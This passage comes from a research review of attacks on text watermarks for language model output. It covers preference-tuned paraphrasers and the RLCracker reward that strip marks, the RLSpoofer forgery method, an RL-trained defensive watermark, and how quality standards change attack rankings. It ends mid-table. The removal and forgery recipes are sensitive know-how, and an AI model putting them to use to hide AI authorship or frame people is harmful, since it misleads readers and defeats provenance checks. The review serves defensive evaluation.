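One of the paper's samples, a short essay on *Don Quixote*, illustrates the difference. The watermarked original has 463 green tokens and 41 red ones. An untuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters paraphrases it nearly sentence by sentence, and the result has 301 green and 201 red. With half the vocabulary green, the z-score formula gives z ≈ 4.5, so the detector still catches it easily. The tuned model's version has 201 green and 240 red, fewer green tokens than chance would give. It opens with a new sentence about Spain's literary treasure and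 often uses phrases like "timeless tome". The florid style may be part of the method, since uncommon words are one way to avoid the original's wording.

### The results and their settings

The main experiments cover four watermarks: the green list, Aaronson's scheme, Inverse and Binary. Inverse orders the vocabulary according to the key and uses a keyed number to pick a token. Binary turns tokens into strings of bits and uses the key to influence each bit. The paraphrasers have between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the provider's models have 13 or 70 billion. ChatGPT supplied the topics for 1,000 training prompts, and the tests used 296 other prompts for book reports, stories and fake news.

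The attack costs under $10 because it needs little computation. About 7,000 samples of 512 tokens come to 3.6 million tokens, which take 33 minutes to generate at the reported 1,800 tokens a second. That roughly matches the half hour that Diaa and colleagues estimate for Inverse. The green list takes about three times as long because fewer of the rewrites evade detection. Running the detector and the quality checks brings the total for the data to just under five GPU hours, and fine-tuning adds about two.

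The headline evasion rates come from two different experiments, both at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Provider's model | Watermark tested | Paraphraser | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion | Each of the four | Llama 2 7B, tuned on the same watermark | At least 96.6% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | Each of the four | Llama 2 7B, tuned on another watermark | At least 94.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Aaronson's | Llama 2 7B, untuned | 61.8% |
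| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Aaronson's | GPT-3.5, untuned | 86.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Aaronson's | Llama 2 7B, tuned on another watermark | 90.9% to 97.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Aaronson's | Qwen2.5 7B, tuned on Aaronson's | 97.3% |

In the 70-billion-parameter experiment, tuning Llama 2 on a different watermark from the one tested cut the share of texts that the detector caught from 38% to between 2% and 9%. The improvement over untuned GPT-3.5 is much smaller, since the detector caught only 14% of its texts, though their quality was slightly lower than that of the best tuned models' texts. The evasion rates of 61.8% without tuning and 96.6% with it shouldn't be compared directly, because they involve different provider models and the second is a minimum over four watermarks.

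The same experiment slightly weakens the claim about unseen watermarks. The minimum evasion rate of 94.3% holds for the 13-billion-parameter model, but the paraphraser tuned on Binary reached only 90.9% against the 70-billion-parameter one. Training on all four watermarks didn't help. That paraphraser evaded detection at least 96.3% of the time, compared with at least 97.0% for the one trained only on Aaronson's scheme.

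Tuning matters more when the watermark is strong. Diaa and colleagues trained the paraphraser only against a green-list watermark that adds 4 to green tokens' scores, then tested it with values from 1 to 8. The results table seems to have its headings for evasion and quality swapped, because as printed, a strong watermark would go undetected in 95% of unattacked texts. With the headings switched back, the untuned Llama 2's evasion rate falls from 96% to 60% as the watermark gets stronger, while the tuned model's falls only from 99% to 96%. A stronger watermark also lowers the quality of the provider's own text, which scores 0.71 at the highest setting, down from about 0.95.

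An attacker can now get similar results without training anything. In *The Mark Fades*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a genetic algorithm that keeps 40 candidate rewrites of each passage and recombines the best of them over five generations. The algorithm has no information about which watermark was used. It uses another language model to identify words that are unusual in their context, and a paraphraser to rework the text around them. Across several watermarks, including a version of SynthID, it succeeded more than 90% of the time. But the attacker has to repeat this search for each passage, using a model such as GPT-4o-mini or a 70-billion-parameter Llama, while a tuned paraphraser needs one pass and runs on much less powerful hardware.

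### Why tuning on one watermark works on others

Diaa and colleagues think the attacks transfer because all the watermarks they surveyed act on individual tokens. A rewrite that breaks up the original token sequence damages any of them. They suggest that the paraphraser could learn from one watermark to avoid repeating token sequences, find replacements that reduce quality only slightly, and judge how much change is enough, then use these skills on the rest.

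The experimental settings make the four watermarks even more alike, because in all of them the randomness at each position depends on the key and a sliding window of three tokens. If the rewrite copies four tokens in a row, the last one still carries the watermark, whichever scheme the provider uses. Shorter copied runs carry almost none of it. Avoiding copied runs of four tokens is therefore the right strategy against all four watermarks, so the attack should transfer between them.

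In a harder test, reported in an appendix, Diaa and colleagues ran a Qwen2.5 paraphraser tuned on Aaronson's scheme, and another tuned on a watermark called Unigram, against several watermarks, including SynthID. Unigram uses one fixed green list, so there is no window to disrupt and the paraphraser has to avoid the favoured words themselves. Against both Unigram and SynthID, no other attack combined evasion and quality better than the tuned paraphrasers. This is better evidence that the transfer doesn't depend on the shared window, though all of these watermarks still work through the choice of tokens.

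Nicks and colleagues saw a similar pattern with detectors that don't use watermarks. Training against a detector built on the language model RoBERTa reduced the AUROC of a smaller RoBERTa detector from 0.78 to 0.55, but left DetectGPT, which works on a different principle, at 0.81. In both cases, how well an attack transfers seems to depend a lot on how similar the targets are.

If watermarks are weak because they act on tokens, a watermark in the meaning of the text should hold up better. MBZUAI, where two of the three researchers work, suggests this in *Challenging the promise of invisible ink in the era of large models* (2025), but calls it an open problem. The evidence since then is mixed. *PASA*, which ties its randomness to meaning, lost less to DIPPER than token-based schemes did. But *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) reports that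 ordinary paraphrasing cut detection of its semantic watermark from 99.3% to 43.0%, at a false positive rate of 1%, so moving the signal away from individual tokens isn't enough by itself.

The most informative test is in *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026). Its watermark is a pattern that the model is instructed to write in, and the sampling software adds nothing. The attack was RLCracker, a watermark remover that Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train by reinforcement learning without access to the detector. RLCracker evaded detection in about 98% of cases under the loosest quality limit, but in only 0.3% to 7.3% under the strictest limits, where plain paraphrasing by a language model still succeeded in 38% to 55%. This fits the token explanation fairly well, because RLCracker could still remove the pattern but only by damaging the meaning,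 which it hadn't needed to do with token-based watermarks. None of these three studies tried preference tuning against its own semantic watermark, so it is not yet known how much less effective Diaa and colleagues' method would be.

### Old models, an automatic judge and no countermeasures

The models in the main experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and current ones are far better, so the results probably understate the threat. Diaa and colleagues found that larger paraphrasers preserved text quality better at similar evasion rates. The age of the watermarks is a bigger problem. OpenAI's textGrain didn't exist at the time, and the test of SynthID used a public implementation and texts of at most 256 tokens, so the results don't carry over directly to the watermarks now in commercial products.

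The tests also leave out source code and question answering, where it's hard to guess whether the attack would work better or worse. The watermark is weaker in such predictable text, but the attacker has fewer ways to rewrite a line of code or a correct answer.

Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, scored the quality of the rewrites, and there was no human evaluation. GPT-4o-mini gave consistent results as a second judge, but Diaa and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are noisy and may not match human opinion. A more specific problem is that the judge grades a text against the original writing prompt and doesn't compare the rewrite with the watermarked version. In the *Don Quixote* sample, the watermarked text mentions the windmills, a puppet play and a barber. The tuned rewrite drops all three and could still get full marks as an essay on the novel. That may be fine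 for a student, but less so for someone who needs the content intact, and researchers disagree about how much content a successful attack may lose.

Diaa and colleagues also did not test a provider that responds to the attack, though they suggest that designers could train future watermarks against the released paraphrasers. The attacks may leave some detectable signal. At a false positive rate of 10%, the paraphrased texts evaded detection 80% of the time with the green list and 77% with Aaronson's scheme, compared with 90% for unwatermarked text. A provider that collected 100 independent texts from one user would expect about 10 flags by chance, with a standard deviation of 3, but 20 or more if the texts came from one of these paraphrasers.

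## Reinforcement learning to remove or forge watermarks

RLCracker, unlike Diaa and colleagues' attacker, doesn't need a watermark detector to sort rewrites for training. Huang and colleagues train it on watermarked samples and reward it for moving towards an estimate of how ordinary text would read. They also offer a theory of why watermarks are vulnerable to such attacks, but the theory supports less than it first seems to.

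### The adaptive robustness radius

The adaptive robustness radius is the smallest change to watermarked text that lets it evade the detector when the adversary can choose the best prompt and weights for the paraphraser. In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Huang and colleagues approximate this radius by measuring distances between probability distributions.

Take a paraphraser with a given prompt and given weights, and let P be the distribution of its rewrites of watermarked text. The detector gives each rewrite a score and flags those above a threshold, here called δ. The scores have a mean of μ, and σ² limits how widely they spread. An attack replaces P with some other distribution Q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are:

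D(Q‖P) = the average of log(Q/P) over texts drawn from Q

If P produces two versions of a text equally often and Q produces the first version nine times in ten, the divergence D(Q‖P) is about 0.37. For this paraphraser, the KL version of the radius is the smallest D(Q‖P) at which the average score under Q is δ or lower. The worst-case radius is the smallest KL radius over all the prompts and weights the adversary could use.

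Nobody can search all possible distributions, so Huang and colleagues derive a certificate, a lower bound on the radius, in four steps.

1. A standard inequality limits how far an attack can lower the average score. For any positive λ, the drop is at most (D + log E[e^(λ(μ − f))])/λ, where f is the score and E is the average under P.
2. The scores are assumed to be sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance σ². The logarithm is then at most λ²σ²/2, so the drop is at most D/λ + λσ²/2.
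3. This limit is lowest at λ = √(2D)/σ, where it equals σ√(2D).
4. To reach the threshold, the average has to drop by μ − δ. The attack therefore needs a divergence of at least (μ − δ)²/(2σ²).

With a mean score of 6, a threshold of 4 and a variance of 1, the certificate is (6 − 4)²/2 = 2. If the adversary finds a prompt that lowers the mean to 4.5, the certificate falls to 0.5²/2 = 0.125, a sixteenth of its earlier value. Once the mean is at or below 4, the certificate is zero.

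### What the certificate leaves open

The certificate concerns the average score, but a detector classifies each text separately. If the scores in this example follow a normal distribution, 2.3% of texts fall below 4 without any attack. An adversary who lowers every score by 1.4 uses a divergence of 1, half the certified minimum. The average is still about 4.6, but roughly 28% of texts now evade detection.

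The preprint also gives a bound for individual texts: the share that evades detection is at most e^(D − ρ), where ρ is the certificate. Its proof applies the inequality from step 1 to the exponential of the score, where the inequality doesn't hold, and the bound fails in this example. If the adversary favours low-scoring texts until 44% of the output scores below 4, and otherwise leaves the distribution alone, the divergence is 0.99. At that divergence, the bound would allow at most 37% of the output to score below 4.

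The certificate also depends heavily on σ². Real detector scores vary with subject matter because predictable text carries a weaker watermark. Raising the variance in the example from 1 to 4 lowers the certificate from 2 to 0.5.

The biggest gap is that the certificate is only a lower bound on the radius, so it can fall while the radius stays the same. If the certificate falls from 2 to 0.125, the radius could be 5 in both cases. Huang and colleagues prove that giving the adversary more prompts and weights to choose from can't increase the worst-case radius. This is true of any minimum over a larger set, and it doesn't prove that the radius gets smaller.

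There are two exceptions. If the mean falls to the threshold or below, the radius is zero, because the paraphraser's normal output already evades detection on average. If the scores are exactly normal, the certificate equals the radius, so the two shrink together. The 2025 preprint claimed to prove that an adversary can substantially reduce the radius, but the ICML abstract claims this only for the "approximated radius", a claim that is easier to defend. Experiments would have to show whether training can push the mean below the threshold.

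### A reward that doesn't use the detector

RLCracker starts with a small language model and 100 watermarked answers, each paired with its question. The model rewrites each answer several times, and training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) makes the rewrites that score above their group's average more likely.

The reward has three parts. One measures whether the rewrite keeps the meaning, using P-SP, an automatic similarity score that is 1 for texts with the same meaning. Another keeps the rewrite fluent by penalising text to which a language model assigns low probability.

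The third part substitutes for the detector. A frozen copy of the starting model estimates each token's probability under two prompts. One is an instruction to paraphrase the watermarked answer, so the model tends to reuse the answer's words. The other contains only the question, so the model's estimates approximate ordinary text. The reward is higher for tokens that are more likely under the second prompt than under the first.

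Suppose the watermarked answer contains "overcast". When paraphrasing that answer, the frozen copy might give "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 10%, but given only the question, it might give each 30%. On average, this part of the reward equals the logarithm of the ratio of a word's probability given only the question to its probability when paraphrasing. That is log(0.3/0.6) ≈ −0.7 for "overcast" and log(0.3/0.1) ≈ 1.1 for "grey", so the model learns to write "grey".

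This reward mostly discourages copying and does not measure any watermark, which probably explains why it works on so many watermarking schemes. Diaa and colleagues' paraphrasers also learned to avoid copying through preference training.

Huang and colleagues apparently used the watermark detector to choose their training settings, though the training itself doesn't use it. They compared settings by how often the watermark disappeared, which can only be measured with a detector. The choice matters because results vary a lot with the balance between the parts of the reward. For one model, the weight on the anti-watermark part differs thirtyfold between watermarks. An attacker without a detector would have to guess the settings or test them on their own copy of the watermark, which requires knowing the watermarking method.

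### Results on ten watermarks

Huang and colleagues tested eight watermarks that work by raising the scores of chosen tokens and two that work through sampling, including SynthID-Text. They used five attacking models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but the preprint gives results after training for only four. Training took two to six GPU hours. A rewrite counts as a success if the detector does not flag it and its P-SP similarity to the watermarked text is above 0.7.

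The headline result is for a model with 3 billion parameters on 1,500-token texts with the Unigram watermark. After training on 100 texts of about 500 tokens, the model succeeded 98.5% of the time, compared with 6.75% for GPT-4o. Its results on other long texts are clearly weaker:

| Watermark, 1,500-token texts | 3B model, same prompt, untrained | 3B model, trained | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 4.5% | 98.5% | 6.75% |
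| PF (sampling-based) | 42.8% | 77.8% | 49.3% |
| Green list, self-hashing version | 56.8% | 77.0% | 61.8% |
| EWD (detector gives unpredictable tokens more weight) | 27.3% | 73.0% | 10.3% |
| SWEET (marks only unpredictable tokens) | 35.5% | 71.5% | 20.5% |
| X-SIR (green list based on meaning) | 45.3% | 66.5% | 50.3% |

The three other trained models mostly scored between 60% and 80% on long texts, though the smallest model scored only 48.5% on an ordinary green list. On Unigram, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only about 64%, so the 98.5% is unusually high even for this attack.

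GPT-4o's 6.75% is also misleading, because the model removed the Unigram watermark from 92.8% of the texts. Its rewrites had an average similarity of only 0.58, so most of them failed the quality condition. The gap between 98.5% and 6.75% almost entirely reflects how much meaning the rewrites preserved, as measured by P-SP. Most of the untrained models also had lower similarity on Unigram texts than on EWD texts. Perhaps the Unigram originals were repetitive or awkward, and a good paraphraser lowered its similarity score by tidying them up.

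The similarity condition also limits RLCracker on other long texts. The smallest model removed the EWD watermark from about 94% of them, but only 63% also met the similarity condition. A stricter condition would lower that figure further, as it did for the instruction-based watermark in *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation*.

The detectors in these tests were also fairly easy to evade, because most of the green-list schemes used a threshold of z = 4. A rewrite with a z-score of 3.5 counts as a successful evasion at that threshold, but a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would flag it. Evasion rates for RLCracker and for Diaa and colleagues' paraphrasers therefore aren't directly comparable.

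Training matters less on 500-token texts, where simpler methods already do well. On the EWD watermark, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 39% of the time before training with a basic prompt, and 76% when it reasoned before rewriting. After RLCracker training, it succeeded 93% of the time. Against SynthID-Text, GPT-4o succeeded 96.8% of the time with a simple request to rewrite, compared with 93.0% for the trained 3-billion-parameter model. In a few cases, reasoning worked better than training. For instance, on long texts with the self-hashing green list, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 76% with reasoning and 68% with RLCracker.

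RLCracker needs little data. On 500-token EWD texts, the success rate depended only slightly on the number and length of the training samples:

| Training data | 0.6B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 samples of 250 tokens | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| 100 samples of 500 tokens | 91.5% | 93.3% |
| 200 samples of 1,500 tokens | 92.8% | 95.3% |

A provider might use several keys, so Huang and colleagues also trained on samples from four keys, with 25 from each. Success fell by at most five percentage points. But the test texts used one of those four keys, so this experiment didn't test how well the attack would work after the provider switched to a new key. The smallest attacker, trained on output from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also succeeded on 96% of EWD texts from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but both sets of texts used the same key, so this test has the same limitation.

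The shared key matters most for Unigram, since its green list never changes. A model trained on 100 samples could learn which words are on the list and avoid them. This may partly explain the 98.5% result, though the weaker results for other models suggest that this is hard to do reliably.

### Why forgery is a separate failure

Removing a watermark lets AI text pass as unmarked, while forging one makes text the model didn't write appear marked. Forgery could get a company blamed for text its model didn't write, or make a student's own essay look machine-written. It also weakens genuine detections as evidence, because anyone confronted with a flagged text could claim that somebody forged the mark. Li and colleagues therefore evaluate removal and forgery as separate attacks, along with stealing information about the watermark.

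A watermark that is hard to remove can be easier to forge. In piggyback forgery, the attacker takes real watermarked text and changes a few words to reverse its meaning or add something offensive. In the earlier 200-token text, which had 130 green tokens and a z-score of about 4.2, changing four separate tokens affects at most eight positions. If those positions revert to being green half the time, the text loses about one green token on average, and its z-score falls only to about 4.1. The detector would still attribute the altered text to the original model with nearly the same confidence.

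Piggybacking limits what the attacker can write, since most of the text must stay the same. Attackers with access to the detector can instead revise a text until the detector flags it. Without such access, they can collect output from the watermarked model and train their own model to imitate it. Earlier attacks of this kind needed either knowledge of the watermarking method or as many as 10,000 training examples.

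### A forger trained on 100 pairs

Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *RLSpoofer*, reduce this to 100 pairs, each containing an ordinary text and the watermarked model's paraphrase of it. The attacker only needs to be able to send texts to that model. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters wrote the ordinary texts used for training, although the paper calls them human.

The reward is close to RLCracker's in reverse. A frozen reference model estimates each token's probability when rewriting the ordinary text, P_h, and when rewriting the watermarked paraphrase, P_wm. The forger gets a higher reward for tokens that the watermarked paraphrase makes more likely:

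r = c · log(P_wm/P_h)

The factor c is 1 minus the probability of the most likely token under P_h. It is large where many tokens would fit and close to zero where only one would. Suppose the watermarked paraphrase doubles a token's probability, so the log ratio is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the most likely token has a probability of 30%, the reward is 0.7 × ln 2 ≈ 0.49. If it has a probability of 99%, the reward is only about 0.007. Huang and colleagues justify the factor with a theorem showing that, for a fixed KL divergence from P_h, the probability that can move between tokens shrinks to zero as one token becomes certain.

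A second reward measures similarity to the ordinary text and to the watermarked paraphrase, and uses the lower score. Training also includes supervised fine-tuning on the watermarked paraphrases to keep the model from drifting.

All of these parts seem necessary. For a 4-billion-parameter forger against EWD, removing the factor c lowered the success rate from 56.5% to 35.5%, and removing the supervised part lowered it to 33.5%. Supervised fine-tuning alone on the same 100 pairs never succeeded.

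Huang and colleagues tested five attacking models on six watermarks with 500-token texts. A forgery counts if the detector flags it and its similarity to the original text is above 0.7. They compared RLSpoofer with distillation, which here means supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs:

| Watermark | Distillation, 4B model, 10,000 pairs | RLSpoofer, 4B model, 100 pairs | RLSpoofer, range over five models |
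|---|---|---|---|
| EWD | 51.3% | 56.5% | 53.5–56.5% |
| SWEET | 37.3% | 52.3% | 50.5–54.5% |
| Green list | 57.0% | 58.0% | 52.0–58.0% |
| Unigram | 28.0% | 54.8% | 49.5–54.8% |
| PF | 6.0% | 62.0% | 29.0–62.0% |
| PMark (based on sentence meaning) | 21.5% | 36.3% | 29.5–36.3% |

Against the ordinary green list and EWD, RLSpoofer's main advantage is that it uses less data. Distillation with a hundred times as many examples does about as well, and it does slightly better against both schemes for one of the 3-billion-parameter models. RLSpoofer does much better against Unigram and PF, where distillation mostly fails. Preference training with 7,000 pairs works very well for removal but was nearly useless for forgery, where the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded at most 1% of the time against the four green-list schemes.

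A success rate of 56.5% is more serious for forgery than for removal, because someone hiding AI use needs the particular text they hand in to pass, while someone trying to embarrass a company needs only one flagged text. If attempts succeed independently at that rate, three attempts produce at least one forgery with a probability of about 92%. The strict threshold of z = 4 also makes forgery harder. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would accept more forgeries, but it would also catch more of RLCracker's rewrites.

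Many of the forgeries pass the detector but lose too much of the text's meaning to count as successes. Without the similarity condition, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rises to 87% on EWD and 83% on PF. The preprint describes the loss of meaning on PF as minimal, while the ICML abstract of *RLSpoofer* calls it small. The average similarity on PF is 0.77, which fits "small" better.

The result for PF is also fragile, since success was about 21% with 50 training pairs, 61% with 100 and 25% with 200. Huang and colleagues suggest that PF's watermark is harder to capture with more data, but the chosen settings may have suited only one training set. Some of the apparent successes on PMark could be ordinary false positives, because even preference training, which barely forged the green-list schemes, scored between 6% and 25% on it.

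Forgers trained on one watermark sometimes succeed on another, but the results are hard to interpret. Forgers trained on EWD and SWEET each succeeded about half the time on the other scheme, which is unsurprising because the two schemes used the same key and chose green lists in the same way. More strangely, a forger trained on PF succeeded 52.5% of the time on EWD but only 0.25% on SWEET, even though text that triggers either the EWD or the SWEET detector should often trigger the other. The paper's explanation, that the watermarks' weaknesses overlap in only one direction, doesn't account for this difference.

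A stronger attacker isn't always better at forging watermarks. An 8-billion-parameter model forged PF 29.8% of the time when it served as its own reference model, but 58.5% when a 0.6-billion-parameter model took that role. This is probably because the larger model rewrites watermarked text so thoroughly that the watermark is lost, which makes its paraphrases a poor guide to what watermarked text looks like.

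### A watermark trained against removal and forgery

Defenders can also use reinforcement learning. In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a watermark to survive paraphrasing but disappear after malicious edits. To watermark a finished text, a small "mapping model" picks a green list based on the text's meaning, and a language model then paraphrases the text, favoring green tokens. To check a suspect text, the mapping model builds a list from that text, and the detector measures the share of green tokens. The list should stay much the same after a faithful paraphrase but change when the meaning changes.

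At each training step, another language model attacks the watermarked text in three ways. It paraphrases the text, reverses its sentiment or inserts hate speech. Let D be the detection score, roughly the average probability that the text's tokens are green. The reward is

R = D(watermarked) + D(paraphrased) − D(sentiment reversed) − D(hate speech inserted) − penalties

The penalties apply to unwatermarked text that scores far from 0.5, whether or not it has been through the same three attacks. Without the penalties on attacked text, the mapping model learned to give a low score to any text containing hate speech, whether or not the text had ever carried a watermark.

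The results below are AUROC values for news-like web text and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. High values are better in the first two columns of results and low values in the last two, because a maliciously edited text should no longer look watermarked:

| Watermark | Unedited | Paraphrased | Sentiment reversed | Hate speech inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
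| PostMark (inserts chosen words) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| The team's earlier semantic watermark | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The trained watermark is slightly less detectable but resists both kinds of attack much better. It improves on the team's earlier watermark mostly for paraphrasing and hate speech, with little change for reversed sentiment. Text quality is about the same as with the other methods.

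The loss of detectability may be larger than it looks, because AUROC is a poor measure of performance at a low false positive rate. If scores for watermarked and unwatermarked texts are normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.973 on unedited texts would catch about two thirds of unedited watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. It would catch about half of paraphrased ones. The detector for the ordinary green list would catch nearly all unedited watermarked texts but only about 7% of paraphrased ones.

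Making the mark disappear after edits protects the provider from blame for the altered message, but it also gives users a way to remove the mark. If a user asks a model for a favourable article and then reverses its slant, this detector is trained not to flag the result, even though it is still largely AI-written.

The adversaries in these tests were fairly weak. In the 2025 preprint of the same paper, An, Liu and colleagues (2025) listed translation, summarisation and learned stealing attacks as untested. The published version adds three tests:

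- **A different paraphraser:** After rewriting by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the AUROC was 0.99.
- **Translation:** After translation into Chinese and back, it was 0.94, slightly below PostMark's 0.96.
- **Stealing:** An attacker collected 5,000 watermarked versions of the same input and tried to work out the green list from word frequencies. The attacker did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50, compared with 0.83 for PostMark, where the attacker had only 1,000 versions.

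None of these adversaries was fine-tuned against the watermark. The model that supplied the attacks during training was also fixed, so it didn't adapt as the watermark improved. RLCracker would be an obvious next test, since it only needs samples. RLSpoofer might pose a bigger problem, because a service that watermarks existing text by paraphrasing it gives users the pairs of original and watermarked text that RLSpoofer trains on.

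The defender also needs much more compute for training than the attacker. An and colleagues report about five minutes per step on four GPUs for 1,000 steps, or roughly 330 GPU hours, and the defender has to retrain the mapping model for each new language model. Training RLCracker takes at most six GPU hours on older hardware.

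## When a removed watermark counts as a successful attack

Removing a watermark counts as a successful attack only if the resulting text meets a quality standard, since a blank page would also evade every watermark detector. The evasion rate therefore depends on how the researchers measure quality and where they set the threshold.

Researchers use two standards for a successful attack. For Zhang and colleagues, if x is the prompt, y the watermarked answer and y′ the attacker's version, the attack succeeds when the detector fails to flag y′ and Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y), where Q is a quality score between 0 and 1. A completely different essay can therefore count as a success if it scores at least as high as the original. Huang and colleagues, who trained RLCracker, instead require y′ to stay close in meaning to y. The first standard is enough for a student who needs any decent essay, but someone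 hiding the origin of a particular report needs to preserve its content, including names and figures.

### What the quality measures miss

| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| P-SP similarity | Averages learned vectors for the word pieces in each text, then compares the two averages | Word order, and small changes that reverse the meaning |
| Model judge | A language model grades a text or picks the better of two | Lost details, if the judge only sees the prompt; its grades can also be wrong |
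| Coverage | A language model grades how much of the original's substance survives, from 1 to 5 | Clumsy prose and invented additions |
| Perplexity | Measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model | Whether the text is true, relevant or faithful to the original |

Because P-SP works with averages, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" count as identical. Deleting one "not" from a 500-word text barely changes the score.

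P-SP scores can also conflict sharply with a judge's. Li and colleagues tested attacks on book reports that a Qwen model had written with a SynthID watermark. Reports attacked by swapping individual tokens had an average P-SP of 0.88, slightly above the 0.87 for plain rewriting by a language model. But Prometheus, a language model trained to grade text, gave the token swaps 2.5 out of 5 and the rewrites 3.8. Swapping tokens leaves most of the words in place, so the average vector hardly changes even if the sentences no longer read well.

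Perplexity is lowest for text that a language model can predict easily. If the model gave every token in a text a one in four probability, the perplexity would be 4. A sentence repeated twenty times also has very low perplexity, so researchers mostly use perplexity to check fluency alongside another measure.

Language models are imperfect judges of whether an altered text has kept its quality. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) collected human verdicts on 795 altered texts and tested how well language models could predict them. The best judge, a GPT-4o fine-tuned for the task, had an F1 score of 77%. A perfect judge scores 100%, and the score falls when a judge approves bad texts or rejects good ones. Some models near the top of a general leaderboard for judging answers did worse than an ordinary model with a suitable prompt.

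Coverage is the strictest of these measures about content. A text scores 5 if it keeps every claim, name, number and qualification, and 4 if it loses one or two minor details. This measure suits the person with the report but is too strict for the student, because an equally good essay that makes different points would score low.

### How a quality requirement changes the ranking of attacks

*MarkSec*, Li and colleagues' toolkit, reports attack success both with and without a quality requirement. They ran five removal attacks on six watermarks, using text from three language models and 100 prompts from each of three datasets. The watermarks were SynthID, three kinds of green list, and two schemes that change the model's probabilities but, averaged over keys, favour no token. An earlier platform, WaterPark, also tested watermarks against a broad range of removal attacks. Li and colleagues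 say that WaterPark is mainly for comparing watermarks, while MarkSec is mainly for comparing attacks.

The five attacks are DIPPER, plain rewriting by a language model, token swapping, a version of Zhang and colleagues' random walk, and SIRA. SIRA uses a second language model to find the words with the highest self-information, which is −log of a word's probability. A word with a 90% chance of coming next has a self-information of about 0.1, and a word with a 1% chance has about 4.6. SIRA blanks out these surprising words and has a model fill the gaps. This targets the watermark well because predictable words carry little of it. But surprising words also tend to carry the content, such as names and figures, which may be why SIRA damages texts more than ordinary rewriting does.

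None of these off-the-shelf attacks uses the detector or trains against one.

Li and colleagues calculate the two success rates with different denominators:

- **Raw success** is the number of removed watermarks divided by the number of texts in which the detector found the watermark before the attack.
- **Quality-constrained success** is the number of texts that lost the watermark and scored at least 3 out of 5 from Prometheus, divided by all texts.

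The difference shows up in the results for an ordinary green list on web text from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The counts of removed watermarks here are worked out from the published rates, assuming 100 texts per attack:

| | SIRA | DIPPER |
|---|---|---|
| Texts detected before the attack | 93 | 93 |
| Watermarks removed | About 76 | About 73 |
| Raw success | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Removed with adequate quality | 42 | 63 |
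| Quality-constrained success | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Share of removals with adequate quality | About 55% | About 86% |

SIRA removes slightly more watermarks, but DIPPER produces about 50% more usable texts. The quality check rejected about 34 of SIRA's texts, fewer than the 40 implied by subtracting its rate of usable texts from its removal rate. The rest of that gap comes from the seven texts that the detector had missed from the start.

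The denominators matter far more on other data. Plain rewriting removed SynthID's watermark from 178 of the 192 web texts in which the detector had found it (93%), and from 112 of the 113 such answers to general instructions (99%). Raw success was therefore higher on the general instructions, but quality-constrained success was much lower, at 52% compared with 85%, because the detector had found the watermark in only 113 of the 200 answers. In the most extreme case, the detector for one green-list scheme found almost no watermarks in the answers to general instructions, so every attack had a quality-constrained success of zero, which could easily be mistaken for perfect robustness.

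Averaging the published results for web text over all watermarks and models gives a clear change of ranking:

| Attack | Raw success | Quality-constrained success |
|---|---|---|
| SIRA | 90% | 51% |
| Plain rewriting | 87% | 69% |
| Token swapping | 85% | 29% |
| DIPPER | 82% | 59% |
| Random walk | 79% | 36% |

Results for token swapping are missing for three of the 18 combinations of watermark and model, so its averages aren't strictly comparable with those of the other attacks. Plain rewriting still leads on average if the threshold is 2 or 4 instead of 3. However, DIPPER or SIRA beats it in four of the 18 combinations, including the green-list example above, where plain rewriting had a quality-constrained success of 0.57.

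SIRA's loss of quality varies a lot with the model that wrote the text. Its quality-constrained success averages 71% on text from Qwen but only about 40% on text from Llama and Mistral. A test on Qwen alone would have made SIRA look nearly as good as plain rewriting.

The quality scores come from one automatic judge, without independent human ratings. Li and colleagues later screened all 26,096 outputs with simple rules and examined 251 suspicious ones more closely with help from an AI system. They found 254 invalid outputs, such as empty, repetitive or irrelevant texts. Twenty of these had counted as quality-constrained successes, too few to change the ranking. However, they mainly looked for obvious failures and would have missed a fluent text with the wrong facts.

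A separate comparison includes attacks that first learn something about the watermark. The best of these, B4, collects watermarked output, learns to approximate its distribution and rewrites text to move it away from that distribution. Across four green-list settings, B4's quality-constrained success ranged from 60% to 83%, compared with 59% to 80% for the best attack from the main comparison. Learning about the watermark clearly helped in only one of these settings.

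### RLCracker when the content has to survive

In August 2026, *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* tested RLCracker and measured success at several levels of coverage as well as P-SP. Because in-context watermarks come from an instruction in the prompt, someone other than the model's developer can add them. Conference organisers, for example, can hide such an instruction in a manuscript to catch reviewers who paste the manuscript into a chatbot. The study used three kinds of instruction: to favour tokens from a given list, to favour words that start with certain letters, and to begin sentences with letters that spell out a secret string.

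The attacker trained RLCracker on 100 watermarked samples. The table gives the share of texts that evaded a detector with a false positive rate of 1% and also met the quality requirement:

| Watermark | Attack | Coverage ≥ 2 | Coverage ≥ 3 | Coverage ≥ 4 | Coverage ≥ 4.5 | P-SP ≥ 0.7 | P-SP ≥ 0.9 |
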